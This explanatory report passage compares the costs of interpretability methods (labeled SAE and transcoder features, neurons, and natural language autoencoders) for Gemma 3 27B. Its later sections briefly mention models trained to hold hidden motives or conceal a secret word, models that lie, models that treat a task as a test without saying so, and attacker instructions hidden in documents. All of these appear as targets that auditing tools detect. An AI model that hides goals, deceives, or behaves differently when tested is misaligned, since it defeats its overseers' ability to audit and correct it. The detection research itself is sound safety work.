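
### Whether the features, the score or the labeler is at fault

Parkhamchuk and Payne take their result as weak evidence that the features themselves limit how good the labels can be, because many may have no clean one-sentence description. They sorted the 27 features by how much of each feature's activation fell on a single token. The best label from any method averaged 91.6% for the most concentrated features and 76.7% for the most diffuse.

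Some features seem impossible to label. One in layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B is active on African history, database manuals, Python code and tourist guides to Venice. *Not all features are created equal* reports two labels for it, "hashtags" and "concepts related to specific, focused subjects", and both scored close to chance. A better labeler would have helped only if there is a pattern that nobody has spotted.

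But a low ceiling on the score could equally mean that the scorer cannot apply a complicated label. The experts' results suggest this, since one of their labels held up in manual testing but scored well below chance. A fairer test of the features would not use labels. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses intruder detection, in which a person or a model sees several passages and picks the one where the feature is not active. If nobody can find the intruder, the passages have no visible theme and no label could do well. On 56 features, human success at this task correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. Squaring these gives 48% and 25%, so differences between features explain a good part of the variation in scores, but at least half comes from the label, the scorer and chance.

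There are other reasons to distrust the score. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing tests of GPT-2 features stored on Neuronpedia. The software put an average of 3.6 marks on the inactive passages and 1.9 on the active ones. Given the number that inactive passages carry, a rule that counted the marks without seeing the label reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, against 0.838 for the language models that read the label. When Chen removed the difference in marks and ran Llama 3.1 70B again, its accuracy barely changed, so this model had probably not been relying on the number of marks. A high fuzzing score alone is poor evidence that the label is good, though Chen does not show that published rankings of features are wrong. Even labels that score well can mislead about what a unit does in the model, as *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations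 of Neurons* found for the ones GPT-4 was most confident in.

Features that mainly affect the output get poor labels because of the labeling method. Parkhamchuk and Payne put these at about 15% of the features they looked at. Delphi doesn't show the labeling model which words a feature promotes, and neither detection nor fuzzing rewards a label that mentions them. Paulo and colleagues propose a score based on intervention, in which they turn the feature up and measure whether the new output makes the label more likely. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on it than features with high ones, which suggests that some apparently meaningless features have a meaning that the usual tests cannot detect.

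For simple features, the labeler is the least likely to limit label quality. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored little better than those of Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to a human's. Still, 12 of the 50 Delphi labels were too broad, too narrow, false or unclear, and a more careful labeler could have avoided these problems. On this evidence, scoring limits label quality the most. As long as "so far" scores higher than a more complete label, paying for better labelers will mostly produce labels that suit the scorer.

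### The running example at current prices

The 2024 prices are out of date. *Explanation-Guided Evolution of LLM-driven Feature Engineering* (2026) lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a thirtieth of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost. Most of that drop comes from switching to a cheaper class of model. GPT-4o mini already cost $0.15 and $0.60 in July 2024, so prices at the bottom of the market have not fallen much.

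For all 16.25 million features in the wider transcoder set of Gemma 3 27B, the costs are:

| Step | Claude Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per feature | $1,800 | $4,750 | $90,000 |
| Detection, 5 examples | $1,400 | $3,600 | $68,000 |
| Detection, 100 examples | $29,600 | $78,800 | $1.5 million |
| Fuzzing, 100 examples | $33,900 | $90,400 | $1.7 million |
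| Simulation token by token, 100 examples | $1.2 million | $3.0 million | $59 million |

The number of features and the prices of the two small models are published. The token counts come from EleutherAI's table and from Paulo and colleagues, who worked on other models, so applying them to Gemma 3 27B is an assumption. The frontier rates are also assumptions.

Labelling the features and computing both 100-example scores for each costs $174,000 with DeepSeek, or 1.1 cents per feature. Labelling accounts for less than 3% of this. The total is $65,000 with Haiku and $3.3 million with a frontier model. Paying people to label the features, at five minutes each, would cost $203 million and produce no scores.

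These totals may be too low, because many current models write out reasoning before they answer. Labeling and scoring one feature takes 41 calls. If each call used 500 tokens of reasoning, the DeepSeek total would triple, rising by $360,000. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives measured figures for a model that predicts protein structures. Judging 141 of that model's features took about 18,000 output tokens and cost $0.20 per feature. Protein features are harder to judge than the "so far" feature, but at that price the Gemma set would cost $3.3 million.

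Other choices lower the cost. Around 70% of the input for detection and fuzzing is repeated instructions, for which many providers charge less. Specialized scorers are also cheaper. Chen tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. At its price, detection on 100 examples would cost about $9,400 for the whole Gemma set.

Scoring only a sample of the features saves the most money. Someone who wants to know how good the labels are on average can score a random 10,000 features on both tests for about $104 with DeepSeek. A score for every feature is useful only to people who will look up individual labels and need to know which ones to trust, and they can buy scores as needed. A short prompt's attribution graph on Gemma 2 2B can have up to 5,000 features. Labelling and testing that many would cost about $54, compared with $150 to $300 for the person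 who reads the graph.

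## Finding the units to study: dictionaries, neurons and model size

The labeling prices so far cover only features that have already been found. The cost of finding them is the term D in the cost identity, and most of it comes from training a dictionary. Google has trained dictionaries for Gemma 3 27B and released them for free. A team studying a model without public dictionaries has to train its own or use units that need no extra training, such as the model's neurons.

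### The cost of one training token

Suppose an activation contains d numbers and the dictionary has n features. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder is a matrix of d × n numbers and the decoder is another, so the SAE has about 2dn parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to compute the result and four to work out how each parameter should change. That gives

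dictionary cost per token = 6 × 2dn = 12dn

The same rule applies to the model itself. A standard layer has about 12d² parameters (4d² in the attention part and 8d² in the feed-forward part), so a model with L layers costs 6 × 12Ld² = 72Ld² operations per training token. One dictionary on every layer costs 12dnL, so

all dictionaries / model = 12dnL / 72Ld² = n / (6d)

For Gemma 3 27B, with d = 5,376 and n = 262,144, the formula gives a ratio of 8.1. The actual parameter counts, 177 billion for the wider transcoder set and 27 billion for the model, give 6.5. The formula's ratio is higher mainly because Gemma's layers have closer to 15d² parameters than 12d². The formula also ignores the computation that attention uses to compare tokens, and it assumes a dense calculation, which includes every multiplication, even for features whose value is zero.

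A timing published by Google DeepMind suggests that 12dn is about right. Eight of its TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations for a dictionary of 131,072 features in 45 milliseconds, which it reports as 50.8% of their peak speed. For Gemma 2 9B, where d is 3,584, the formula gives 2.3 × 10^13 operations per batch. Doing that many in 45 milliseconds would take 52% of peak speed.

Training Gemma's dictionaries therefore takes six to eight times as much compute per token as training Gemma did. The total is still much smaller, because a dictionary needs far less text. Google trained Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion tokens. For the first Gemma Scope, released in 2024 for the older Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind used 4 billion tokens for the narrowest dictionaries, 16 billion for the widest and 8 billion for the rest. Training the wider transcoder set for Gemma 3 27B on 8 billion tokens would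 take 8.5 × 10^21 operations, or 5,900 GPU-hours, and cost $17,700. At the same speed and rental price, training Gemma would take about 1.6 million GPU-hours and cost $4.7 million, so the dictionaries would cost 0.37% as much.

The dimensions, Gemma's 14 trillion tokens and the rental price are published. The six operations per parameter and the speed of 400 trillion operations a second are assumptions, as are the 8 billion tokens, a figure carried over from the first Gemma Scope.

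### Running the model and storing its activations

Training a dictionary requires activations, which come from running the model. This takes two operations per parameter per token, because the model itself isn't being trained. For 8 billion tokens, Gemma 3 27B needs about 300 GPU-hours, or $900. One run produces the activations of every layer, but a team can use them all as they appear only if it trains all 62 transcoders at the same time. If the team trains one transcoder at a time and reruns the model for each, stopping at the layer it needs, the runs cost about $28,000 in total, which is more than the cost of training the transcoders.

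The alternative is to save the activations to disk. One location in one layer of Gemma 3 27B produces 5,376 numbers per token, so at four bytes each, 8 billion tokens fill 172 terabytes. A transcoder needs two locations, the input and the output of the feed-forward part, so saving both for every layer takes about 21 petabytes. At an assumed retail price of $20 per terabyte per month, this storage would cost about $430,000 a month.

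Google DeepMind nevertheless found that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Google runs its own disks and presumably pays far less than retail. For a team that rents disks, storing the activations from one location costs $3,440 a month and generating them again costs at most $900, so storage saves money only if about four or more training runs a month reuse the same data. DeepMind did reuse its data heavily, because it trained several dictionaries for most locations, each with a different number of active features, and wanted to retrain them at will. Training a single dictionary for Gemma 2 9B required reading more than a gibibyte of data per second, so the team built servers that read each activation once and passed it to several training jobs.

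The first Gemma Scope took roughly 6.5 × 10^22 operations, based on either of two figures DeepMind has published. The paper puts the compute at over 20% of that used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and the announcement puts it at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. That is 45,000 GPU-hours, or $135,000 at the prices used here, for more than 400 dictionaries (over 2,000 counting the variants) with more than 30 million features in total. The project also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, which would cost around $450,000 a month at the assumed retail price.

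Google DeepMind reports that Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and training over 1 trillion parameters, but it does not say how much compute it used. The releases listed in the technical paper allow a rough estimate. For the 27B model alone, McDougall and colleagues list SAEs at three locations in every layer and transcoders with and without the linear shortcut, all in two widths and with two target numbers of active features. These add up to about 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as in the single transcoder set priced above. Training each SAE and transcoder on 8 billion tokens would cost about $175,000 in total.

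Staff may well cost more than the computing. The paper has six authors, and assuming six people worked on the release for three months, their time would cost $450,000.

### How many features are enough

All these costs depend on n, which researchers choose. The best evidence on how to choose it comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The rarer a concept was in the training text, the larger the dictionary had to be to include a feature for it. As a rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. For example, Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Combinations of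 broader features may still represent the other boroughs in the reconstruction, but researchers couldn't look those boroughs up as individual features.

Many features in a large dictionary never activate, so they don't count as working. Templeton and colleagues call a feature dead if it stays inactive over 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, where about 12 million of the 34 million features were still active.

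That waste was avoidable. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of activations from OpenAI's GPT-4, and only 7% were dead. To prevent dead features, they set the encoder's initial weights to the transpose of the decoder's and added a training term that uses dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. The dictionary is half the size of Anthropic's largest but has more working features, about 15.6 million.

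Gao and colleagues also measured what more computing buys. For GPT-4, they fitted the reconstruction error to

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the computing spent on the dictionary as a fraction of GPT-4's own training, and an error of 1 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation. The exponent is small. Ten times the computing cuts the second term by only 18%, and halving it takes about 3,800 times as much. The first term doesn't shrink at all, perhaps because some of the structure in activations isn't made of sparse features.

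An error of this size does harm when the reconstruction is put back into the model. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of the 16-million-feature dictionary, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing. The usual measure gave the same dictionary a near-perfect 98.2%, because it compares the damage with that from wiping out the layer's activations entirely, and almost any reconstruction does better than that. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best public SAEs cut a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing. That estimate was for a single layer, and studying circuits means replacing several at once. In the replies, Leo Gao basically agreed, while Neel Nanda of DeepMind cautioned that it is hard to convert the damage into an amount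 of computing accurately.

So even a dictionary of 16 million features misses things that the model uses. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that their dictionaries were orders of magnitude too small, and that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more computing than training the model. The running example makes it possible to put numbers on this:

| Features per layer | Training tokens | Cost for 62 layers | Share of Gemma's training cost |
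|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | $640 | 0.01% |
| 262,144 | 8 billion | $17,700 | 0.37% |
| 16.8 million | 40 billion | $5.6 million | 118% |
| 1 billion | 570 billion | $4.8 billion | about 1,000 times |

The first two rows use the widths that Google released. The third gives every layer of Gemma a dictionary as large as the one OpenAI trained for a single layer of GPT-4, which alone takes more compute than training Gemma did. The last row follows Anthropic's rule of thumb for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Its token count is extrapolated from the third row, using Gao and colleagues' finding that the text needed to finish training a GPT-4 dictionary grows as n^0.65. They point out that this trend must break eventually, because each feature would end up with almost no text to learn from. The last row is therefore more likely too low than too high for a dense calculation.

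However, only a few features are active on any token, so a program that skips the zeros avoids most of the computation in the decoder and the updates. It still has to compute every feature's value to find out which are active, which takes 2dn operations. In principle, this reduces the operations per token from 12dn to a little over 2dn, and the cost in the third row falls below $1 million. The fourth row would still cost far more than Gemma.

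A billion features may also be unnecessary, because a larger dictionary can reduce its error without finding any new concept. For example, points around a circle differ only in their angle. A dictionary trained on them can keep reducing its error by adding features that each cover a shorter arc, and a person reading the labels would see dozens of units where the model has one. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token reconstructs everything perfectly without explaining anything.

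According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team historically focused primarily on decomposing models into components to understand them fully, but its priorities shifted substantially during 2026 toward research that can help safety work soon.

### Whether the cost grows faster than the model

For dictionaries, interpretability gets harder in proportion to a model's size only under one particular assumption about n.

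Let P be the number of parameters. If a model's depth grows in proportion to its width, then P grows as d³, and the cost of a token for all the dictionaries, which depends on L × d × n, grows as P^(2/3) × n. What happens next depends on how n grows:

| Growth of n | Cost per token | Total cost if tokens grow as n^0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | P^0.67 | P^0.67 |
| In proportion to width d | P | P^1.22 |
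| In proportion to parameters P | P^1.67 | P^2.32 |

For comparison, the compute needed to train the model grows as P per token, and as P² in total if its developers increase the text in proportion to the parameters. Relative to that, dictionaries take less compute as P grows in the first two cases and more in the third. The ratio stays constant if the dictionary grows at about P^0.8.

Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that adding features reduces that error less in larger models. This counts against a fixed n. But they kept the number of active features constant, and a larger model might use more features at a time. They also measured reconstruction error, which, as the circle shows, isn't the same as the number of concepts. Templeton and colleagues' result suggests that n may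 depend on how rare the concepts of interest are, and therefore on the questions researchers want to ask. A large model represents more rare concepts than a small one, but a team that only cares about deception or medical advice may not need them.

In practice, Google kept n fixed. McDougall and colleagues used the same two standard widths for every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million parameters to 27 billion. The largest model got no more features per layer than a model a hundredth of its size, so comparing results across the family is little help in estimating how many features the largest one needs.

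Cross-layer transcoders add another source of growth. Each feature reads from one layer and writes to every later one, which gives smaller and clearer circuits because a concept that persists through many layers needs only one feature. But the decoder needs a separate matrix for every pair of layers, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the depth. With 262,144 features in every layer, a cross-layer set for Gemma 3 27B would have about 2.8 trillion parameters, 16 times as many as the ordinary set. McDougall and colleagues made computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers by skipping multiplications by zero, but they still had to hold all the parameters in memory, spread over many chips. They released cross-layer transcoders that span the whole model only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For the larger ones, they released a related kind of dictionary that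 covers four layers.

### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons take no work to find, but researchers gave up on them because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several groups have now returned to them with better tools and larger models.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features on a grammar test. The model (Llama 3.1 8B) reads a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars" and has to prefer "have" to "has". The researchers ranked all the units by their influence on this preference, kept the top few as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activation. With m as the strength of the preference,

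faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full preference. They also ran the test in reverse, removing the circuit and keeping everything else, which should bring the score close to 0.

About 200 neurons, or one in 2,300, were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. The SAE circuits were no smaller at the same accuracy. Arora and colleagues got similar results on two Gemma 2 models with Google's dictionaries.

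Earlier comparisons favored dictionaries over neurons largely because of two problems with the methods used. Researchers had often measured the output of the feed-forward part, where the contributions of different neurons are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The usual way of estimating influence was also noisy. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which was more accurate and, in their setup, needed one backward pass through the model instead of ten. RelP therefore reduces the compute needed to find each circuit, and using neurons avoids the compute needed to train a dictionary.

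Choosing between "have" and "has" is a simple task, and the example sentences all come from four templates. But Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's experiment on state capitals. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by adjusting them. Neurons also have the advantage of being the model's own parts. A circuit of features always leaves a remainder that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, which may contain the explanation.

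### Goodfire's tests

Even a small circuit can consist of parts that nobody can describe. The standard explanation for confusing neurons is superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same one. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has tried to show that most neurons can be described. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Cammarata went back to the image model where the idea of superposition took hold and blamed its confusing neurons on ordinary flaws in its architecture. In versions with the same size and training data but later architectural improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

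For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model slightly larger than the running example. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative sides, or "poles", separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Neurons that seem to mix concepts often detect a single concept that has grown. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on what counts as one thing, and treats it as a rough guide to the state of the network. The estimate comes from people who already expected neurons to have one job each, so it needs a test that doesn't rely on anyone's judgment of what "one job" is.

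The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The paper then traces what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and finds that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest.

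AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways. A second model that saw only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, and substituting these predictions for a switched-off neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Models could also use the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

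The 95% result is the weakest of these because random text is easy to rule out, as in the detection tests on features. The 73% result is much more convincing because a vague description wouldn't be enough to imitate the neuron inside the model, but it covers only strong activations.

### Anthropic's two posts on neurons

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published two posts from its Fellows program. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), looks mainly at what a neuron adds to the model's output. Each neuron adds one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, so its effect can be simple even when varied inputs activate it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both in a passage about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a passage about who wrote one of the Gospels. Someone who compared the two passages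 might conclude that the neuron mixes computer security with religion. An automated label based on when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A person could therefore read how the model recalls a fact, but would have to read many neurons.

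*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests how useful neurons are in practice. They detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Neurons need no training or labeled data for these tasks, so they are attractive when a team wants an answer quickly or has no examples of the behavior it fears. If it has examples, a trained classifier is probably worth the small extra cost.

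### Objections to the neuron results

The most direct challenge concerns model size. Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it reports how many neurons must be kept per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. As the Gemma 3 models get larger, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger models have many more neurons. The same pattern holds in the three other families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, where the number needed grows by a factor of between 1.4 and about six.

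The work of reading neurons grows with model size, but more slowly than the parameter count. Gemma 3 27B has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest Gemma 3, but only 36 times as many neurons, and it needs about 20 times as many neurons per token.

inneratom-ai also questions whether Goodfire's model is typical. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, out of their test. Once that expert counts too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the reported 7.8%. If all the neurons compete in a single ranking, 12% are enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent tidiness came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into similar groups. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire used and doubts that the result would carry over, because that model's router depends much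 less on what the token is.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a broader problem. Researchers took up this work partly to catch unexpected behavior in unfamiliar situations, and how hard a network is to interpret depends on the text one tests it with. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary web pages may fail on exactly the inputs that matter for safety. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results hold for their closed models, though it expects at least some to transfer. Both points apply equally to dictionaries, which learn from ordinary text and miss whatever is rare in it.

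### Neurons and features in the running example

For Gemma 3 27B, the choice of units looks like this:

| Units | Number in 62 layers | Training cost | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,333,248 | None | About 286,000 |
| Narrow transcoders | 1,015,808 | $640 | 620 to 6,200 |
| Wide transcoders | 16,252,928 | $17,700 | 620 to 6,200 |

The counts are published. The training costs are the estimates above, which exclude the cost of running the model and storing its activations, and they apply only to someone who can't use Google's set. In the last column, the figure for neurons is inneratom-ai's, the number that keeps the loss within 2.9%. The figure for transcoders is Google's target of 10 or 100 active features per layer, which may not keep the loss within the same limit. Despite this difference, a gap of at least 46 times is large enough to matter. There are fewer neurons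 than features in the wide dictionary, but many more neurons are active on any given token.

The grammar circuit has only 200 neurons because they just have to settle a single choice between two verbs while every other neuron stays at its average. The 286,000 have to support the model's whole prediction at every token, with the rest set to zero. A researcher with a narrow question can expect a number closer to 200, while a monitor that accounts for everything the model is doing has to cover all 286,000.

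At the widths Google uses, studying neurons saves much less on training than on labels. If each neuron needs two labels, one per pole, the total is 2.67 million labels. Labeling and scoring them with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at the 1.1 cents each worked out earlier, costs about $29,000, compared with $174,000 for the wide transcoders. The narrow transcoders would cost about $11,000, but they have the fewest features for rare concepts. Avoiding the training cost becomes important only with much larger dictionaries, like the $5.6 million set that gives each layer of Gemma as many features as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

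## Models that describe activations in words: training cost and cost per reading

A team can train a copy of the studied model to describe whole activations in words, instead of labeling features or neurons one by one. The cost of this training is the term A in the cost identity.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the natural language autoencoder (NLA), the method that Anthropic uses. An NLA uses three copies of one model. The target model stays frozen and supplies activations. The verbalizer writes a text about one activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If it succeeds, the text must have carried most of what was in the activation. Nobody needs to know the activation's contents beforehand,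 so the method needs no labeled examples of correct explanations.

The verbalizer has a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The software replaces the embedding of one special token in the prompt with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study and adds a learned linear map at the end.

An untrained copy writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a supervised stage. The researchers cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize what a model would need to keep track of there. One text about Korean history stops at "the Annals of the Jos", and its summary includes the point that the next words have to complete "Joseon Dynasty". The researchers train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and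 the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

Reinforcement learning follows. For each activation h, the verbalizer writes several explanations z, and the reconstructor turns each one into an estimate AR(z). The loss is the average squared error:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor reduces this error by ordinary training. The verbalizer can't learn the same way, because its output is a series of separate word choices. Instead it receives the negative of the error as a reward and learns to favor the explanations that scored best in each group. Results appear as the fraction of variance explained:

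FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Always guessing the average activation h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The verbalizer's readable English comes from the summaries, and a penalty preserves that style because nothing in the loss rewards readability itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the penalty measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved since the supervised stage, and that training balances it against better reconstruction. In early experiments without the supervised stage, some runs ended in garbled text even though FVE was rising.

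### What an NLA for Gemma 3 27B costs to train

Reinforcement learning on Gemma 3 27B raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. It took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100s each, or 576 GPU-hours, which comes to $1,728 at a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. The training time and hardware are published.

The summaries cost extra. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, with summaries for five positions in each of 100,000 documents. If Gemma also needs 500,000 summaries, each with 800 tokens of input and 150 of output, generating them with a frontier model would cost $3,875, more than twice the cost of the reinforcement learning. Using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would cost $189. Fine-tuning on the summaries adds less than $100. The whole NLA therefore costs between $2,000 and $5,700, depending mostly on which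 model writes the summaries, though summaries from a cheaper model might give the NLA a worse start.

One such NLA reads one layer. Training a wide transcoder for one layer of Gemma costs about $285, and labeling and scoring its features with DeepSeek costs another $2,800, so the two approaches have similar fixed costs. Training a dictionary uses billions of activations at a tiny cost each. Reinforcement learning for Bazzani and Mossing's NLA used only 128,000 activations, but the NLA wrote eight explanations for each, about a million in total.

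Covering all 62 layers with separate NLAs would cost $107,000 for the reinforcement learning alone. Few teams would want that, but the choice of layer does affect what an NLA reveals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Explanations from an NLA just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive, while those from an NLA two thirds of the way through mentioned only some of the resulting habits. Bazzani and Mossing found a cheaper option than training more NLAs. They gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once and still had the reconstructor rebuild just one. This NLA picked up more information from early layers and did about as well or better on their other tests. A team can also reuse an NLA on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model, with little loss of FVE according to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with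 Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

### The price of further gains

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that FVE grows roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Each equal gain therefore multiplies the total cost by the same factor. To put numbers on this for Gemma, assume that the published run had 1,000 steps and that FVE was 0.38 at the first:

| FVE | Training steps | Reinforcement learning cost |
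|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | $173 |
| 0.71 | 1,000 | $1,728 |
| 0.82 | 10,000 | $17,280 |
| 0.93 | 100,000 | $172,800 |

Only the FVE and cost in the second row are measured. Ten times the training would add 0.12 to FVE instead of 0.11 if the run had 500 steps, and 0.09 if the run had 5,000. The line must also flatten eventually, because FVE can't exceed 1.

The later rows probably would not be worth buying even at a lower price. Bazzani and Mossing tested their NLAs throughout 500 rounds of training, and every score improved dramatically in the first 100. After that, the explanations kept getting better at revealing a word that the target model had learned to conceal. But they got worse at naming the technique behind a mathematical answer and at identifying when a book was written, even though reconstruction was still improving. Scores for guessing the age of a blog's author stayed flat.

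One likely reason is that the loss rewards whatever helps the reconstructor, which may be a quotation from the text that is no use to an auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw the writing get steadily worse during training. A team with little money could reasonably stop after a fifth of the usual run, which would save about $1,400 for Gemma, unless it is looking for something like the secret word.

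### The cost of one reading

An NLA has to generate new text for every activation it explains, about 500 output tokens each by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' estimate. Since the verbalizer is as large as the target model, explaining one token takes roughly 500 times as much compute as processing it did. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million output tokens, and they consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

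The NLAs they released for open models, including Gemma 3 27B, write less. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured an average of 130 tokens, with a maximum of 150. The cost of explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript is then:

| | 130 tokens per reading | 500 tokens per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Text written | 1.3 million tokens | 5 million tokens |
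| Gemma 3 27B on a rented H100 | $0.54 | $2.08 |
| A model at frontier prices | $32.50 | $125 |
| A person reading all of it | 65 hours, $9,750 | 250 hours, $37,500 |

The number of tokens per reading is a published figure. The frontier rate is an assumption, as are the speeds at which Gemma writes (2,000 tokens a second on one H100) and a person reads (250 words a minute).

For a model of Gemma's size, generating a 130-token explanation costs about 0.005 cents in compute, while the 23 seconds a person needs to read it cost about a dollar in staff time. Reading a single explanation is rarely enough, because explanations often contain false details and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes that recur over several tokens.

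In practice, another model does most of the reading. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer a yes-or-no question about each. At the DeepSeek price used here, reading 1.3 million tokens of explanations costs $0.35, plus a little for the question. A person then has to read only the explanations that the model flags.

But a model that can read the explanations can also read the transcript, and a frontier model would do so for five cents. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. Qwen was usually more accurate with explanations of its own activations than with the text, but Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. For questions like these, paying for a better reader makes more sense than paying for an NLA. An NLA is worth its price when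 the answer isn't in the text, for example when a model treats a task as a test without writing that it does.

### Reading fewer positions

The simplest way to cut the cost is to explain fewer tokens. Torrielli and colleagues looked for the tokens most worth explaining in transcripts with a known threat, such as an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a document. They counted an audit as successful if at least one explanation was about the threat. The best selection method used only a token's position and its place in the chat format (such as whether it belonged to the user's message or to the markers just before the reply), so it didn't require running the target model.

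Using 5% of positions, this method kept between 95.8% and 100% of the success rate of full coverage on three of four datasets, while choosing positions at random kept 76%, 59% and 100%. On the fourth dataset, which contains lies told by the audited model, the method kept only 81% because the evidence was spread over the whole conversation. Requiring three relevant explanations instead of one also lowered the results, to 57% on the dataset of concealed words.

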